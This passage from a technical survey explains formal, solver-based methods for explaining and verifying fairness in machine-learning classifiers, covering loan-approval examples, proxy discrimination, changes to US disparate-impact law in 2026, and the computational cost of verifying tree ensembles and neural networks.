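Take a child of the same race as both parents. If every combination of values were possible, the only sufficient reason for approving the couple would be {s₁, s₂}, which contains no protected feature. But if two of the features are true, all three people are of the same race and the remaining feature must be true as well. That leaves five possible cases:

| Child and first parent | Child and second parent | The two parents | Decision |
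|---|---|---|---|
| Same race | Same race | Same race | Suitable |
| Same race | Different | Different | Unsuitable |
| Different | Same race | Different | Unsuitable |
| Different | Different | Same race | Suitable |
| Different | Different | Different | Unsuitable |

The agency approves all same-race couples and no others. The only broadest reason for approving a couple is {s}, where s means that the partners are of the same race, so the decision is unfair.

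### How the definitions relate and how hard they are to test

Cooper and Bousdira call a decision existentially fair if at least one of its broadest reasons contains no protected feature, and universally fair if none of its broadest reasons contains a protected feature. A classifier meets either standard if all its decisions do. They compare these standards with a version of "fairness through unawareness", which requires the same decision for any two possible people who differ only in protected features.

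Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which implies unawareness. If no constraint connects protected features to unprotected ones, the three are equivalent. Otherwise, neither implication can be reversed.

A company's policy on working from home shows how weak unawareness can be. The policy lets everyone who recently took parental leave work from home, except part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. It doesn't mention sex, so it satisfies unawareness. But women who give birth at this company must take both kinds of leave, and men who work part-time can't take both, so the exception excludes all the part-time mothers and none of the part-time fathers. There is only one broadest reason for refusing one of these mothers, {female, part-time}, so the policy isn't existentially fair.

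Existential fairness can also seem too weak. Suppose the adoption agency changes its rule to approve a couple only if both are of the child's race. Every decision then has a broadest reason without s. But the rule also excludes every mixed-race couple, and {s} is another broadest reason for each of those refusals. Requiring only one parent to be of the child's race would be universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira say the choice of standard depends on the field of application, because the constraints are sometimes so tight that only a trivial classifier could be universally fair.

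Some standards are also harder to test than others. A SAT solver can handle questions of the form "is there a pair of people such that...?" Questions that alternate between "there is" and "for every" are harder, and each alternation adds to the difficulty.

| Standard for a classifier | Difficulty of testing it |
|---|---|
| Unawareness | One layer (coNP-complete), so one call to a SAT solver is enough |
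| Universal fairness | At most three layers |
| Existential fairness | At most four layers |

The complexity figures for universal and existential fairness are upper bounds, so the problems may turn out to be easier. Cooper and Bousdira admit that this complexity makes their definitions difficult to apply in practice. However, they identify a condition under which testing unawareness settles existential fairness. Roughly, the condition is that nobody's unprotected values reveal a protected value that other people share. One can test this condition once, before a model exists.

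### Fair reasons, unfair outcomes

Suppose the company with the bonus for men instead pays it to everyone except those who took three months of parental leave. The only broadest reason for refusing a woman who took this leave is {leave}, and the only broadest reason for paying anyone is that they did not take it. The new policy therefore meets universal fairness, the strictest of Cooper and Bousdira's standards, even though only women can lose money under it.

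The policy fails a test that Sonna and Grastien (2025) propose in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. They treat a reason as a factor in proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected feature but covers only people who share the same value of it, as {leave} does. They also prove that whenever a feature can reveal a protected one, two models can treat all real people identically even though only one is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. In the example, one model might withhold the bonus from an imaginary man who took the leave, while another would pay him. Only the second is biased, but the difference between them affects no real employee.

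Their main example is Yahya, a man whom a model trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating has five conditions, including that he is single and wants to buy a car. Sex isn't one of them, but the data contain no single woman who wanted a car loan, so the explanation applies only to men. This may be an accident of the dataset rather than a fact about borrowers, and someone has to judge which. Sonna and Grastien still conclude that Yahya was treated fairly, because they find a matching explanation for women that leads to the same decision. This assumes that one can say which facts about a woman are equivalent to which facts about a man.

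Adding leave to the protected features would also deal with the parental leave case, but protecting every feature that a constraint connects with sex would go too far. Only employed people can be on maternity leave, for example, but that is no reason to forbid a bank from asking whether applicants have a job. Causal definitions of fairness offer a principled way to decide which features to rule out. Cooper and Bousdira adapt one of them, counterfactual fairness, into a purely logical form. One draws an arrow from each feature to everything it helps to cause. A classifier passes if one can express it using only variables that cannot be reached by following arrows from a protected feature. Sex helps to determine who takes the leave, so the bonus policy fails. Some researchers make exceptions for variables that a protected feature influences in a way that practitioners accept. The arrows and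 the exceptions both come from people's knowledge of the world, so one cannot get them from the model alone.

Most real proxies are correlated with a protected feature rather than tied to it by a strict constraint. The standard example is a bank that uses postcodes where people of different races live in separate areas. If race isn't among the model's features, no sufficient reason can include it, and proving that the model doesn't depend on race is trivial. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that researchers have documented discrimination under race-blind practices in education, housing, credit and criminal justice.

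However, not every use of postcodes is a use of race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example with four postcodes, two with mostly white residents and two with mostly black residents. A bank that lends only in the two white areas is using the postcode in place of race, but a bank that lends in one white area and one black area, perhaps because both are suburbs, is not. In a more devious version, the bank favours the white areas but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. This removes the statistical association between race and offers, but the bank still sorts people by race as a step in its decision.

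Datta and colleagues therefore look for proxies among the intermediate steps of a program. They count a step as proxy use if its result is strongly associated with the protected class and influences the output. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) likewise treats association as grounds for calling something a proxy, and causal use as generally necessary for discrimination. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on input-output behaviour can meet a set of natural requirements for proxy use. Sufficient reasons describe only that behaviour, so they can show that a postcode mattered but not whether it stood in for race.

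*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for the task. This is a broader form of individual fairness than independence from protected features. A bank that lends to people who earn 2,000 a month and refuses those who earn 1,999 can pass Darwiche and Hirth's test, even though it treats almost identical applicants differently. A solver could check for this too, but someone would first have to supply the similarity measure, which Dwork and colleagues call hypothetical.

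Group fairness depends on the pattern of decisions across a population, so it can't be judged from a single decision. One version, statistical parity, requires that the people who receive each decision have the same demographic make-up as the population. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to Ana's bank and none of them has missed a payment. If 80 of the men and 50 of the women have a steady income, the bank approves 80% of men and 50% of women. In another town, where 65 of each have a steady income, the same model approves 65% of both. The sufficient reasons for each type of applicant are the same in both towns, so we can't use them to determine whether the bank satisfies statistical parity.

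Conversely, a classifier can satisfy parity even if all its decisions are biased. For example, a bank might lend only to men with a guarantor and women without one. If half of each sex has a guarantor, the bank approves half of the men and half of the women, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different, with no other change. Parity between men and women and between races can also hide unequal treatment of subgroups such as black women, which is why *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) lists fairness to such subgroups as a separate notion.

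### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law similarly distinguishes between how a decision is made and what effects it has. Datta and colleagues explain that disparate treatment means deliberately basing a decision on a protected class itself where the law forbids this. A claim of disparate impact begins with significantly different outcomes for a protected class, whatever their cause. The claimant must then trace those outcomes to a feature correlated with the class, and business necessity can excuse the use of that feature. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the Supreme Court found that a company had discriminated against black employees by requiring a high-school diploma for jobs in which it had little to do with competence. Yet "no diploma" would have been an unbiased reason in Darwiche and Hirth's sense.

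Their test therefore comes closer to detecting disparate treatment than disparate impact. If it finds a biased decision, it shows that the protected feature caused the outcome, which is one element of a disparate treatment claim. It provides no evidence of intent, and it can't rule out disparate impact.

Federal regulators largely stopped applying disparate impact to credit in 2026. On 22 April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

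A lender can violate the new rule even if it proves that its decisions do not depend on protected characteristics. The rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies if the lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics, as quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The same postcode rule can therefore be lawful at one bank and unlawful at another, depending on why each adopted it, even though the sufficient reasons for its decisions are identical.

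Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, which favours the change, points out that disparate-impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, which covers loans secured by homes, and that the rule doesn't alter state law. The rule matters most for loans like unsecured personal credit, and even there its future is uncertain. The Supreme Court has never examined whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act permits disparate-impact claims, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Significantly Revises Equal Credit Opportunity Act Rule, Regulation B*. Two organisations sued to challenge the rule on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

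### A narrow question with a definite answer

Defenders of the formal test can accept all this and reply that the test was never meant to capture all of fairness. "Would this decision have been different if only the applicant's sex had been different?" is a clear question that matters to the applicant, and a solver can answer it for every possible counterpart rather than a sample. If the answer is yes, the solver produces the counterpart, and anyone with access to the model can confirm the result. An auditor who compared only approval rates would find nothing wrong with the bank that lends to men with a guarantor and women without one, but the solver could use any applicant to show that changing only the applicant's sex reverses the decision.

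This seems right, and the test is more flexible than the postcode example suggests. The list of protected features is an input, so a critic who suspects that postcodes stand in for race can add them to the list and run the test again. The result will be crude, because a bank that lends in one white and one black suburb will fail along with a bank that lends only in white areas. But the test will identify decisions that depend on the postcode, and people can then argue about whether the bank had a good reason to use it. Datta and colleagues divide the work in the same way, with a program finding each use of a proxy and human experts judging whether it is acceptable.

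## From one decision to the whole model

Ana's bank could show that every decision it has made so far was unbiased and still have a biased model. A classifier is biased if even one of its possible decisions is biased, and that decision may be about somebody who hasn't applied yet.

### What a proof about every decision requires

Random tests can show that biased decisions are rare, but they can't rule them out. If a bank draws 3,000 applicants at random and finds no biased decisions, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand applicants would get one. Among a million applicants, almost a thousand could still get biased decisions. The estimate holds only for the population the bank sampled.

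Sufficient reasons go further, because each one covers everybody with the listed values. Four of them settle the question for Ana's bank:

- The model refuses anyone without a steady income.
- It approves anyone with a steady income and no missed payment.
- It approves anyone with a steady income and a guarantor.
- It refuses anyone with a missed payment and no guarantor.

Each of the sixteen possible applicants falls under at least one of these reasons, and none of the reasons includes sex, so the model's decisions never depend on sex. Explanations of single decisions can therefore prove a property of the whole model, but only if together they cover every possible input. Covering every input to a trained model could take an enormous number of reasons.

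A solver can also check directly whether a model makes any biased decisions. It is given two copies of the model, which must have the same values for all unprotected features, and checks whether they can give different decisions. If the solver proves that they can't, the model makes no biased decisions. Fairify, a program that Biswas and Rajan published in 2023, does this for neural networks. It first splits the input space into parts, often thousands, so that each query is smaller.

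Checks of a whole model usually fail to prove it fair. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that Fairify proved none of 25 commonly tested classifiers fair. It found counterexamples for 19 and reached no verdict on the other six. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* that an earlier solver-based test, which can also handle trees, verified only two of 40 models. But a single counterexample doesn't show a bank whether the model treats only one strange combination of features unfairly or half of all applicants.

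### Finding the conditions under which a forest is fair

Calzavara and colleagues developed a method to identify people for whom a model is fair. It takes a tree ensemble and a list of protected features, and returns conditions such as "income above 7,000 a month". For anyone who meets one of these conditions, changing the protected features can't change the decision.

The method starts with an existing analysis of the trees, which returns a set of boxes. Each box is a range of values for each feature, and together the boxes contain every input whose decision could depend on a protected feature. They may also contain some inputs whose decisions don't, because the analysis can include too many. The method must then describe everything outside the boxes in a readable form.

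Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two boxes. Suppose that the features are monthly income in thousands and years in the current job. Box A contains incomes above 1 and up to 5, with more than 3 and up to 8 years in the job. Box B contains incomes above 4 and up to 7, with more than 2 and up to 6 years. The algorithm begins with the edges of the boxes, which give it eight simple conditions to test:

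| Condition | Box it overlaps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income at most 1 | None | Fair |
| Income above 7 | None | Fair |
| At most 2 years | None | Fair |
| More than 8 years | None | Fair |
| Income above 5 | B | Try combining |
| At most 3 years | B | Try combining |
| Income at most 4 | A | Try combining |
| More than 6 years | A | Try combining |

In the second round, the algorithm pairs up the four conditions that failed. "Income above 5 and more than 6 years" avoids both boxes, because the first part rules out box A and the second rules out box B. "Income at most 4 and at most 3 years" also avoids both. The other pairs either overlap a box or describe nobody. The six successful conditions now cover everyone outside the boxes, so the algorithm stops.

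With more features, later rounds combine three conditions, then four, and so on. The algorithm skips any combination that falls within a condition it has already proved. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially, so the user may stop the algorithm early. Every condition found by then is correct, but some people who are treated fairly may not meet any of them. If the algorithm finishes, its conditions cover everything outside the boxes.

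One test used a random forest of 13 trees, each asking at most six questions in a row, which was trained on the German credit data with sex as the protected feature. The condition that covered the most people in the training data was

no checking account ∧ savings on record ∧ no other instalment plans.

If a person meets this condition, changing only their sex wouldn't change their rating. Unlike a sufficient reason, the condition doesn't fix the decision, so some people who meet it may be rated good risks and others bad risks. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that a person's savings give the model enough information to make sex irrelevant. That is plausible, but the condition doesn't show it.

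They ran the same test on census data about income and on health insurance data. To see how much the conditions covered, they used people held back from training and 100,000 randomly generated inputs. After six rounds, the results for the largest forests were:

| Data | Accuracy | Held-back people covered | Random inputs covered | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.0% | 99.4% | 76.5% | About 30 minutes |
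| German credit | 73.0% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 5 minutes |
| Health | 81.0% | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13 seconds |

A seventh round would have raised the German figures to 62.5% and 51.4%, the most that the boxes allow. There are many conditions, but a few cover most of the held-back people who could be covered. The ten best covered around 90% of them on the census and health data, and the best twenty covered about 80% on the German data. On random inputs for the census data, the best twenty reached only about 30%.

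These forests are small. The running time grew exponentially with the number and depth of the trees, and Calzavara and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### Measuring how much of the input space is fair

A bank might also want a single number, such as the share of all possible inputs for which changing the protected features leaves the decision unchanged. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) compute this share in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*.

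Their program, BoxQTE, groups inputs by the paths they follow through the trees. Each input follows exactly one path per tree, so three trees with three, four and two paths allow at most 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. All inputs that follow the same combination form a box and get the same output. If two boxes have different decisions and overlap on every unprotected feature, the decision for people in the overlap depends on a protected feature. A solver finds these pairs one at a time, and the program adds up the volume of the unfair regions.

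Before it finishes, the program can give bounds on how much of the input space is fair. If it has checked 70% of the space and found that 5% of the whole is unfair, then between 65% and 95% is fair, depending on the 30% it hasn't checked. It checks the largest boxes first because they narrow this range fastest.

Zhao and colleagues also allow the people being compared to differ slightly in unprotected features, such as income. If a bank lends to people who earn 2,000 a month but not to those who earn 1,999, the test could compare one person from each group, and any model with such a cut-off would fail. To avoid this, the researchers can restrict the test to decisions in which the model has high confidence, which excludes many people close to a cut-off.

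The tests used boosted ensembles of 50 trees on five datasets. BoxQTE computed the exact share in all 25 main tests, in an average of 131 seconds. The best of three versions of a rival method, adapted from work on neural networks, finished only nine within the ten-minute limit. When the test allowed no differences in unprotected features, the model for bank marketing data was fair with respect to age on 91.8% of inputs, and the German credit model was fair with respect to sex on 97.8%. The census model was fair with respect to both sex and race on 100%. BoxQTE proved this in less than a tenth of a second, which suggests that the trees didn't use these features.

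The experiment also shows how much testing can miss. On the German data, 99.96% of inputs were fair with respect to age. Four programs each spent an hour searching for unfair decisions by trying inputs, and the most successful found 1,930. BoxQTE mapped the unfair regions and drew almost a million examples from them in 32 seconds. For one protected feature in the law student data, two of the four programs found nothing in an hour, although 0.09% of the inputs were unfair.

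But the share of the input space that a region covers can differ from the share of people in it. The conditions for the census forest in the previous table covered 99.4% of real people but only 76.5% of random inputs, because most random combinations of features are rare or impossible. The error can also go the other way if many applicants fall into a small unfair region. A bank that wants to know how many customers it treats unfairly therefore also needs data about its customers. The method also scales poorly, because the number of boxes usually grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Fifty trees with eight paths each allow 8⁵⁰ combinations of paths, though many of these describe no possible input.

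### Clusters of different treatment

Both methods treat a decision as either dependent on the protected features or not. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ask how many different treatments people with the same qualifications can receive. They hold a person's unprotected features fixed, try the possible combinations of protected features, and sort the model's scores into groups about 0.05 wide. If there are k groups, they call the model k-discriminant.

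For example, suppose a network scores the same loan application at 0.12, 0.31, 0.33 or 0.58, depending on the applicant's sex and race. The two middle scores fall into the same group, so k is 3. A test that only compares pairs would report a violation, but wouldn't distinguish this case from one where k is 2.

Their program, HyFair, first uses two copies of the network, as Fairify does, but encodes them for a mixed integer linear programming solver. Each unit in the network's hidden layers outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, so one yes-or-no variable per unit is enough to turn the network into linear constraints. The solver then looks for the largest difference between the scores of the two copies. If that difference is at most 0.05, the network passes. Otherwise, HyFair starts a randomised search from the pair of applicants that produced it, looking for an applicant with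 as many different scores as possible.

Akash and colleagues tested 20 networks with between 10 and 318 units, trained on census or bank marketing data. HyFair found more unfair pairs than Fairify in 17 of them. In several of the census networks, the search found people whose scores fell into 20 different groups, the most the experiment allowed. These numbers are lower limits on how much the treatment can vary, because a randomised search can miss worse cases.

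HyFair certified two of the networks as fair, but the results reported for Fairify include counterexamples in both. In one network, the scores for Fairify's counterexamples fell into about four or five groups, which couldn't happen if no two scores differed by more than 0.05. Either one of the programs is wrong or they weren't testing exactly the same thing. A certificate could help settle such a dispute.

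To explain where the unfair treatment occurs, the program also samples inputs near the worst cases and trains a small decision tree to separate those with many groups from those with few. One rule covers people who aren't living with a spouse, work at most 64 hours a week, have capital gains of at most 11,000, and meet conditions on employer type and country of birth. These rules summarise a sample, so they carry no guarantee, unlike the conditions for forests.

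As a remedy, Akash and colleagues had the model decline to decide cases that match the rules. This cut the share of search attempts that found an unfair case from 70.8% to 0.3% in one census network, but in another the share rose from 53.3% to 68.6%. They also retrained the networks on the unfair cases, which lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Retraining often reduced the number of unfair cases, but it often increased the largest number of groups.

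### Training a network to stay fair

Because so few trained networks pass the test, Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair network and train it in a way meant to keep it fair.

The first step, finding a network that can be proved fair, is easy. A network whose weights are all zero gives everybody the same answer, so its answers can't depend on sex. It also can't learn properly, so the starting networks have tiny random weights instead. Fairify proved all six of them fair, taking between 2 and 38 minutes each. These networks are not useful yet. The one for the census data was right 75.4% of the time, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. Fairify also spent almost three hours on a trained census network with 84.85% accuracy. It got through only 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space, found counterexamples to fairness in 15 and couldn't decide the other six.

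To keep the network fair, Zhang and Sun scramble the protected feature during training. The program keeps a person's true value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1),

where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with one of the others. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half, so the recorded sex is no better than a coin toss. The program should choose γ so that, on average, the protected feature has no effect on how training changes the weights. If the network ignores sex before a training step and the step doesn't teach it anything about sex, it will still ignore sex afterwards.

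An effect that cancels out on average can still change individual decisions. Take a network with one weight on sex, coded as +1 or −1, and let the weight start at zero. Each training example pushes the weight up or down, depending on the code. If coin tosses set the codes and all pushes are equally strong, they cancel out on average. But with 64 examples per step, as in the experiments, there will be exactly 32 of each code only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the weight moves slightly away from zero, and even a tiny weight can change the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off.

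Zhang and Sun prove that fairness is preserved in expectation and bound the probability of large deviations. They then say the trained network is "guaranteed" to be individually fair, which doesn't follow. They could have settled the question for these models by running Fairify on the trained networks, but they ran it only on the starting networks.

The results of the tests they did run look very good. For each person in the test data, they changed the protected feature and checked whether the decision changed. It never did in any of the nine combinations of dataset and protected feature. With ordinary training, changing the sex of law students changed the prediction for 74.4% of them. Their method's accuracy averaged 80.2%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training. The largest loss was on the COMPAS data, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took only 2% longer on the census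 data.

An obvious comparison is missing, with a network that never receives the protected feature. Such a network can't depend on the feature, and nobody needs a solver to prove that. Scrambling the feature until it carries no information should give a similar result with a weaker guarantee. Neither these simpler methods nor the solver-based one addresses proxies such as postcodes, so it isn't clear what the solver-based method adds.

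### Group fairness needs a model of the population

All of these proofs are about individual fairness. A proof of group fairness also needs a description of the population, which is the D in D, M ⊨ P.

FairSquare, which Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues published in 2017, takes this description as a small program that generates random people. For Ana's bank, the program might give a steady income to 80% of men and 50% of women, then give 20% of each group a missed payment and 25% a guarantor, independently of everything else. The model approves people with a steady income unless they have a missed payment and no guarantor, so the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% for men and 0.5 × 0.85 = 42.5% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.625, so the model fails if the specification requires at least 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American employment law.

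With numerical features, approval rates can't be computed by multiplying a few probabilities. FairSquare fills the regions of approved and refused people with boxes whose probabilities it can compute, which gives lower and upper bounds on each approval rate. It adds boxes until the bounds are tight enough to show whether the ratio of these rates meets the requirement.

Justicia, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021), turns the problem into a version of SAT in which some variables are random. The solver chooses the values of the protected features, while the other features take their values with stated probabilities. It looks for the groups with the highest and lowest chances of approval, and the difference between those two chances measures the unfairness. The method can also compare groups defined by several features, such as black women and white men.

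### Proofs for screening and medicine

The same techniques can establish safety properties. Gisolfi's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, which translates a voting tree ensemble into a formula for a SAT solver.

Suppose three trees vote on whether to stop a vehicle at a border crossing, and the majority wins. The first votes to stop it if its radiation reading is above 3, the second if the reading is above 5, and the third if it is a lorry. The formula for this model needs a true-or-false variable for each of these three conditions, rules that turn the variables' values into votes, and rules that count the votes and pick the winner. It also needs a rule that any reading above 5 is above 3. Without this rule, the solver could return a vehicle whose reading is above 5 but not above 3.

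Suppose we want to prove that no vehicle with a reading above 5 can pass. We add "the reading is above 5" and "the vehicle passes" to the formula, and the solver finds that it can't be satisfied. We can then remove parts of the formula for as long as the contradiction remains. The remaining parts form a minimal unsatisfiable set, which doesn't include the third tree. This set shows why no such vehicle can pass. The first two trees always vote to stop it, so the third tree's vote doesn't matter. Gisolfi introduces these sets with a similar toy model about playing tennis.

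Ana's sufficient reason has the same structure. Her four feature values and the bank's model are inconsistent with the decision "approve". The contradiction remains if we drop her income and sex, but not if we also drop anything else. Explanations of one decision and of a property of the whole model can both come from a proof that something is impossible, although for a large ensemble the set of contradictory statements may be far too long to read.

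Gisolfi applied the program to models that assess radiation alarms for vehicles at ports of entry. For more than 100,000 cases, he checked whether small changes to the input could change the model's prediction. He also tested whether changing a vehicle's attributes could ever lower the assessed risk, which would matter if a smuggler could choose the vehicle. He wanted predictions to be stable only when they are correct, rather than as stable as possible, because a wrong prediction can also be stable. He used this as a criterion for choosing between models.

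For fairness, the program searches for pairs of people who differ in features such as sex and marital status and get different predictions. It lists all of these counterexamples rather than stopping at the first. Gisolfi turns the list into a diagram with an arrow from each disadvantaged group to the group the model favours over it. The counterexamples can also be used to flag new cases that fit a known pattern of unfairness.

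In a medical application, the specification requires the model to raise an alarm whenever a patient's measurements meet certain conditions. A tree ensemble raises an alarm if enough of its trees vote for one. Lowering the number of votes required can make the model safer, but it also increases the number of false alarms. The program finds the threshold that meets the specification with the fewest false alarms.

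### A controller that is its own explanation

Many systems make a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. Neural networks can learn to control such systems well, but proving properties of these networks is hard. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which uses a trained network to teach a decision tree that then controls the system in the network's place.

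Training a tree only on the network's recorded actions doesn't work well, because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations that the network never encountered and from which the tree hasn't learned to recover. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, records the situations it reaches, labels each with the action the network would have taken, and trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far, repeating this process many times. It also gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have worse consequences. For a controller balancing a pole, for example, the direction of the next push matters much more when the pole is about to fall than when it is upright and steady.

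Bastani and colleagues proved three results about trees trained in this way. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, the tree never loses. In cart-pole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree is stable, meaning it brings the pole back after a small disturbance. For a version of the original Atari game, they proved only a local result, that small changes to the input at particular moments wouldn't change the tree's move. The trees performed as well as the networks used to train them.

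The tree is completely faithful because it is the model that makes the decisions. If the network makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, that faithfulness is no longer guaranteed, and the proofs apply only to the tree. The results for Pong and cart-pole also depend on equations that describe how the ball or the pole moves. If a real cart has more friction than the equations assume, the proof doesn't cover it.

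### Inputs that never occur and properties nobody specified

As with single decisions, a solver that doesn't know the feature constraints can report counterexamples that can't occur. If it finds no counterexample, the proof still holds, because a property that holds for all combinations of feature values also holds for the possible ones.

Restricting the solver to plausible inputs can avoid such false alarms. Gisolfi does this by requiring counterexamples to be close to the training data. But this weakens the proof for people unlike anyone in the training data, who may need it most. Calzavara and colleagues point out that fairness matters especially for minorities, for whom representative data can be hard to collect. An explicit list of constraints is safer than requiring closeness to past cases, because it excludes only impossible inputs, though someone has to write the list and get it right.

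The more serious limit is that a global proof covers every input but only one property. Fairify proved that the starting networks in Zhang and Sun's experiments were individually fair for every possible input, yet those networks had learned nothing, and a network that refused every loan would also have passed. Similarly, a screening model that stops every vehicle satisfies any specification that only forbids letting dangerous ones through. In these cases the missing requirement is obvious, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the problem. It is harder to notice that nobody has specified how the model should treat people who recently moved house, or what a controller should do when a sensor fails. A solver can't find these omissions because it only checks the requirements it is given.

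## Neural networks: what can be proved and what it costs to compute

If Ana's bank replaced its short rule with a neural network, nobody could find sufficient reasons by inspection. The deletion algorithm would still work if a program could check, each time the algorithm tried to drop a feature, whether the decision could then change. For neural networks, this program is a verifier, a solver built to analyze a network's arithmetic. Each check can take a fraction of a second or too long to be practical.

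### How a verifier decides whether a feature can go

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The scores for the two classes are A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − h₂, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. For the instance x₁ = 0.7, x₂ = 0.2, the hidden units are 0.9 and 0.5, so A is 1.4, B is 0.4, and the network predicts class A.

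To find out whether x₂ can be dropped, the verifier can pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers, which is called bound propagation. When two ranges are added, the new lower end is the sum of their lower ends, and the new upper end is the sum of their upper ends. When one range is subtracted from another, the new lower end is the first range's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the new upper end is the first range's upper end minus the second's lower end.

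| | x₂ dropped | x₁ and x₂ dropped |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| A | 1.1 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 |
| B | 0.4 to 1.0 | −0.3 to 1.2 |

If we drop only x₂, A's score is at least 1.1 and B's is at most 1.0, so class A always wins and the explanation doesn't need x₂. If we drop x₁ too, the ranges overlap, and the decision can in fact change, because at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0.2 both scores are 0.3 and A no longer wins. The sufficient reason is therefore {x₁}.

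Overlapping ranges don't always mean that the decision can change. Suppose x₁ were 0.55 instead of 0.7. With x₂ dropped, the same method gives overlapping ranges of 0.8 to 1.4 for A and 0.4 to 1.0 for B. But x₁ is still always larger than x₂, so A is exactly 2x₁ = 1.1, while B is 2x₂, which is at most 1.0. The range for A is too wide because the method doesn't account for the fact that raising x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount. More careful methods preserve such connections by bounding each unit with a linear formula in the inputs. They would give the exact answer here, but their bounds also become loose in deep networks.

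Bound propagation can therefore prove that a feature is unnecessary but not that one is needed, while an exact verifier can prove both. Like HyFair, the exact verifier uses one yes-or-no variable per hidden unit for whether the unit is on (passing its input through) or off, and everything else in the encoding is linear. But 48 units have about 280 trillion on-off patterns, and in the worst case the solver has to search a large share of them.

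### Exact reasons for very small networks

Gomes and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their program tries bound propagation first and calls the exact solver only if the ranges overlap. The ranges still help then, because the solver needs no variable for a unit that they show is always on or always off. In the example with x₁ = 0.55, both units are always on, so no yes-or-no variables remain and the problem becomes easy.

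The program gives the same explanations as the exact method alone, and on larger networks it is much faster. For a network with six layers of 12 neurons that takes small images of digits as input, the average time per explanation fell from 19.5 seconds to 2.1. For one with six layers of eight neurons and larger, 784-pixel images, it fell from almost eight minutes to about two. But the program was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smallest, because computing the ranges took longer than the solver would have. In the 784-pixel example, total solver time for all 20 images fell to 0.13 seconds, and nearly all the remaining 42 minutes were spent computing ranges and rewriting constraints.

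Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, make the solver's problems easier by splitting them. Suppose a hidden unit's input is 2x₂ − x₁, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The input ranges from −0.3 to 0.8, so the unit may be on or off. If we cut the range of x₂ in half, the input is never negative in the upper half, and the solver can treat the unit as always on there. A feature can be left out of the explanation only if the decision can't change in either half.

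In their experiments, they cut the ranges of up to three randomly chosen features, which gives at most eight parts. In networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, three cuts reduced the time by 40% on a heart disease dataset and 37% on Australian credit data, but increased it on two of the other three datasets. In networks with two hidden layers, cutting never reduced the time.

Computing time can grow quickly as layers are added. Without any cuts, explaining a set of decisions on the Australian data took 32 seconds with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. The four-layer network has only 64 hidden neurons and 14 input features. Adding another layer would probably increase the time by far more than a 40% saving would reduce it.

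### Which explanations are hard to compute, and for which models

Better programming can't remove the difficulty altogether. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) summarises what researchers have proved about it, starting with results that Barceló and colleagues published in 2020. In the table, "fast" means that the time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no method can guarantee this unless P equals NP, contrary to a famous conjecture in computer science.

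| What one wants to find | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient reason | Fast | Hard |
| A sufficient reason with the fewest features | Hard | Harder still |
| A contrastive explanation with the fewest features | Fast | Hard |
| A probabilistic reason from which nothing can be removed | Hard | Hard |

Tree ensembles are similar to neural networks in this respect.

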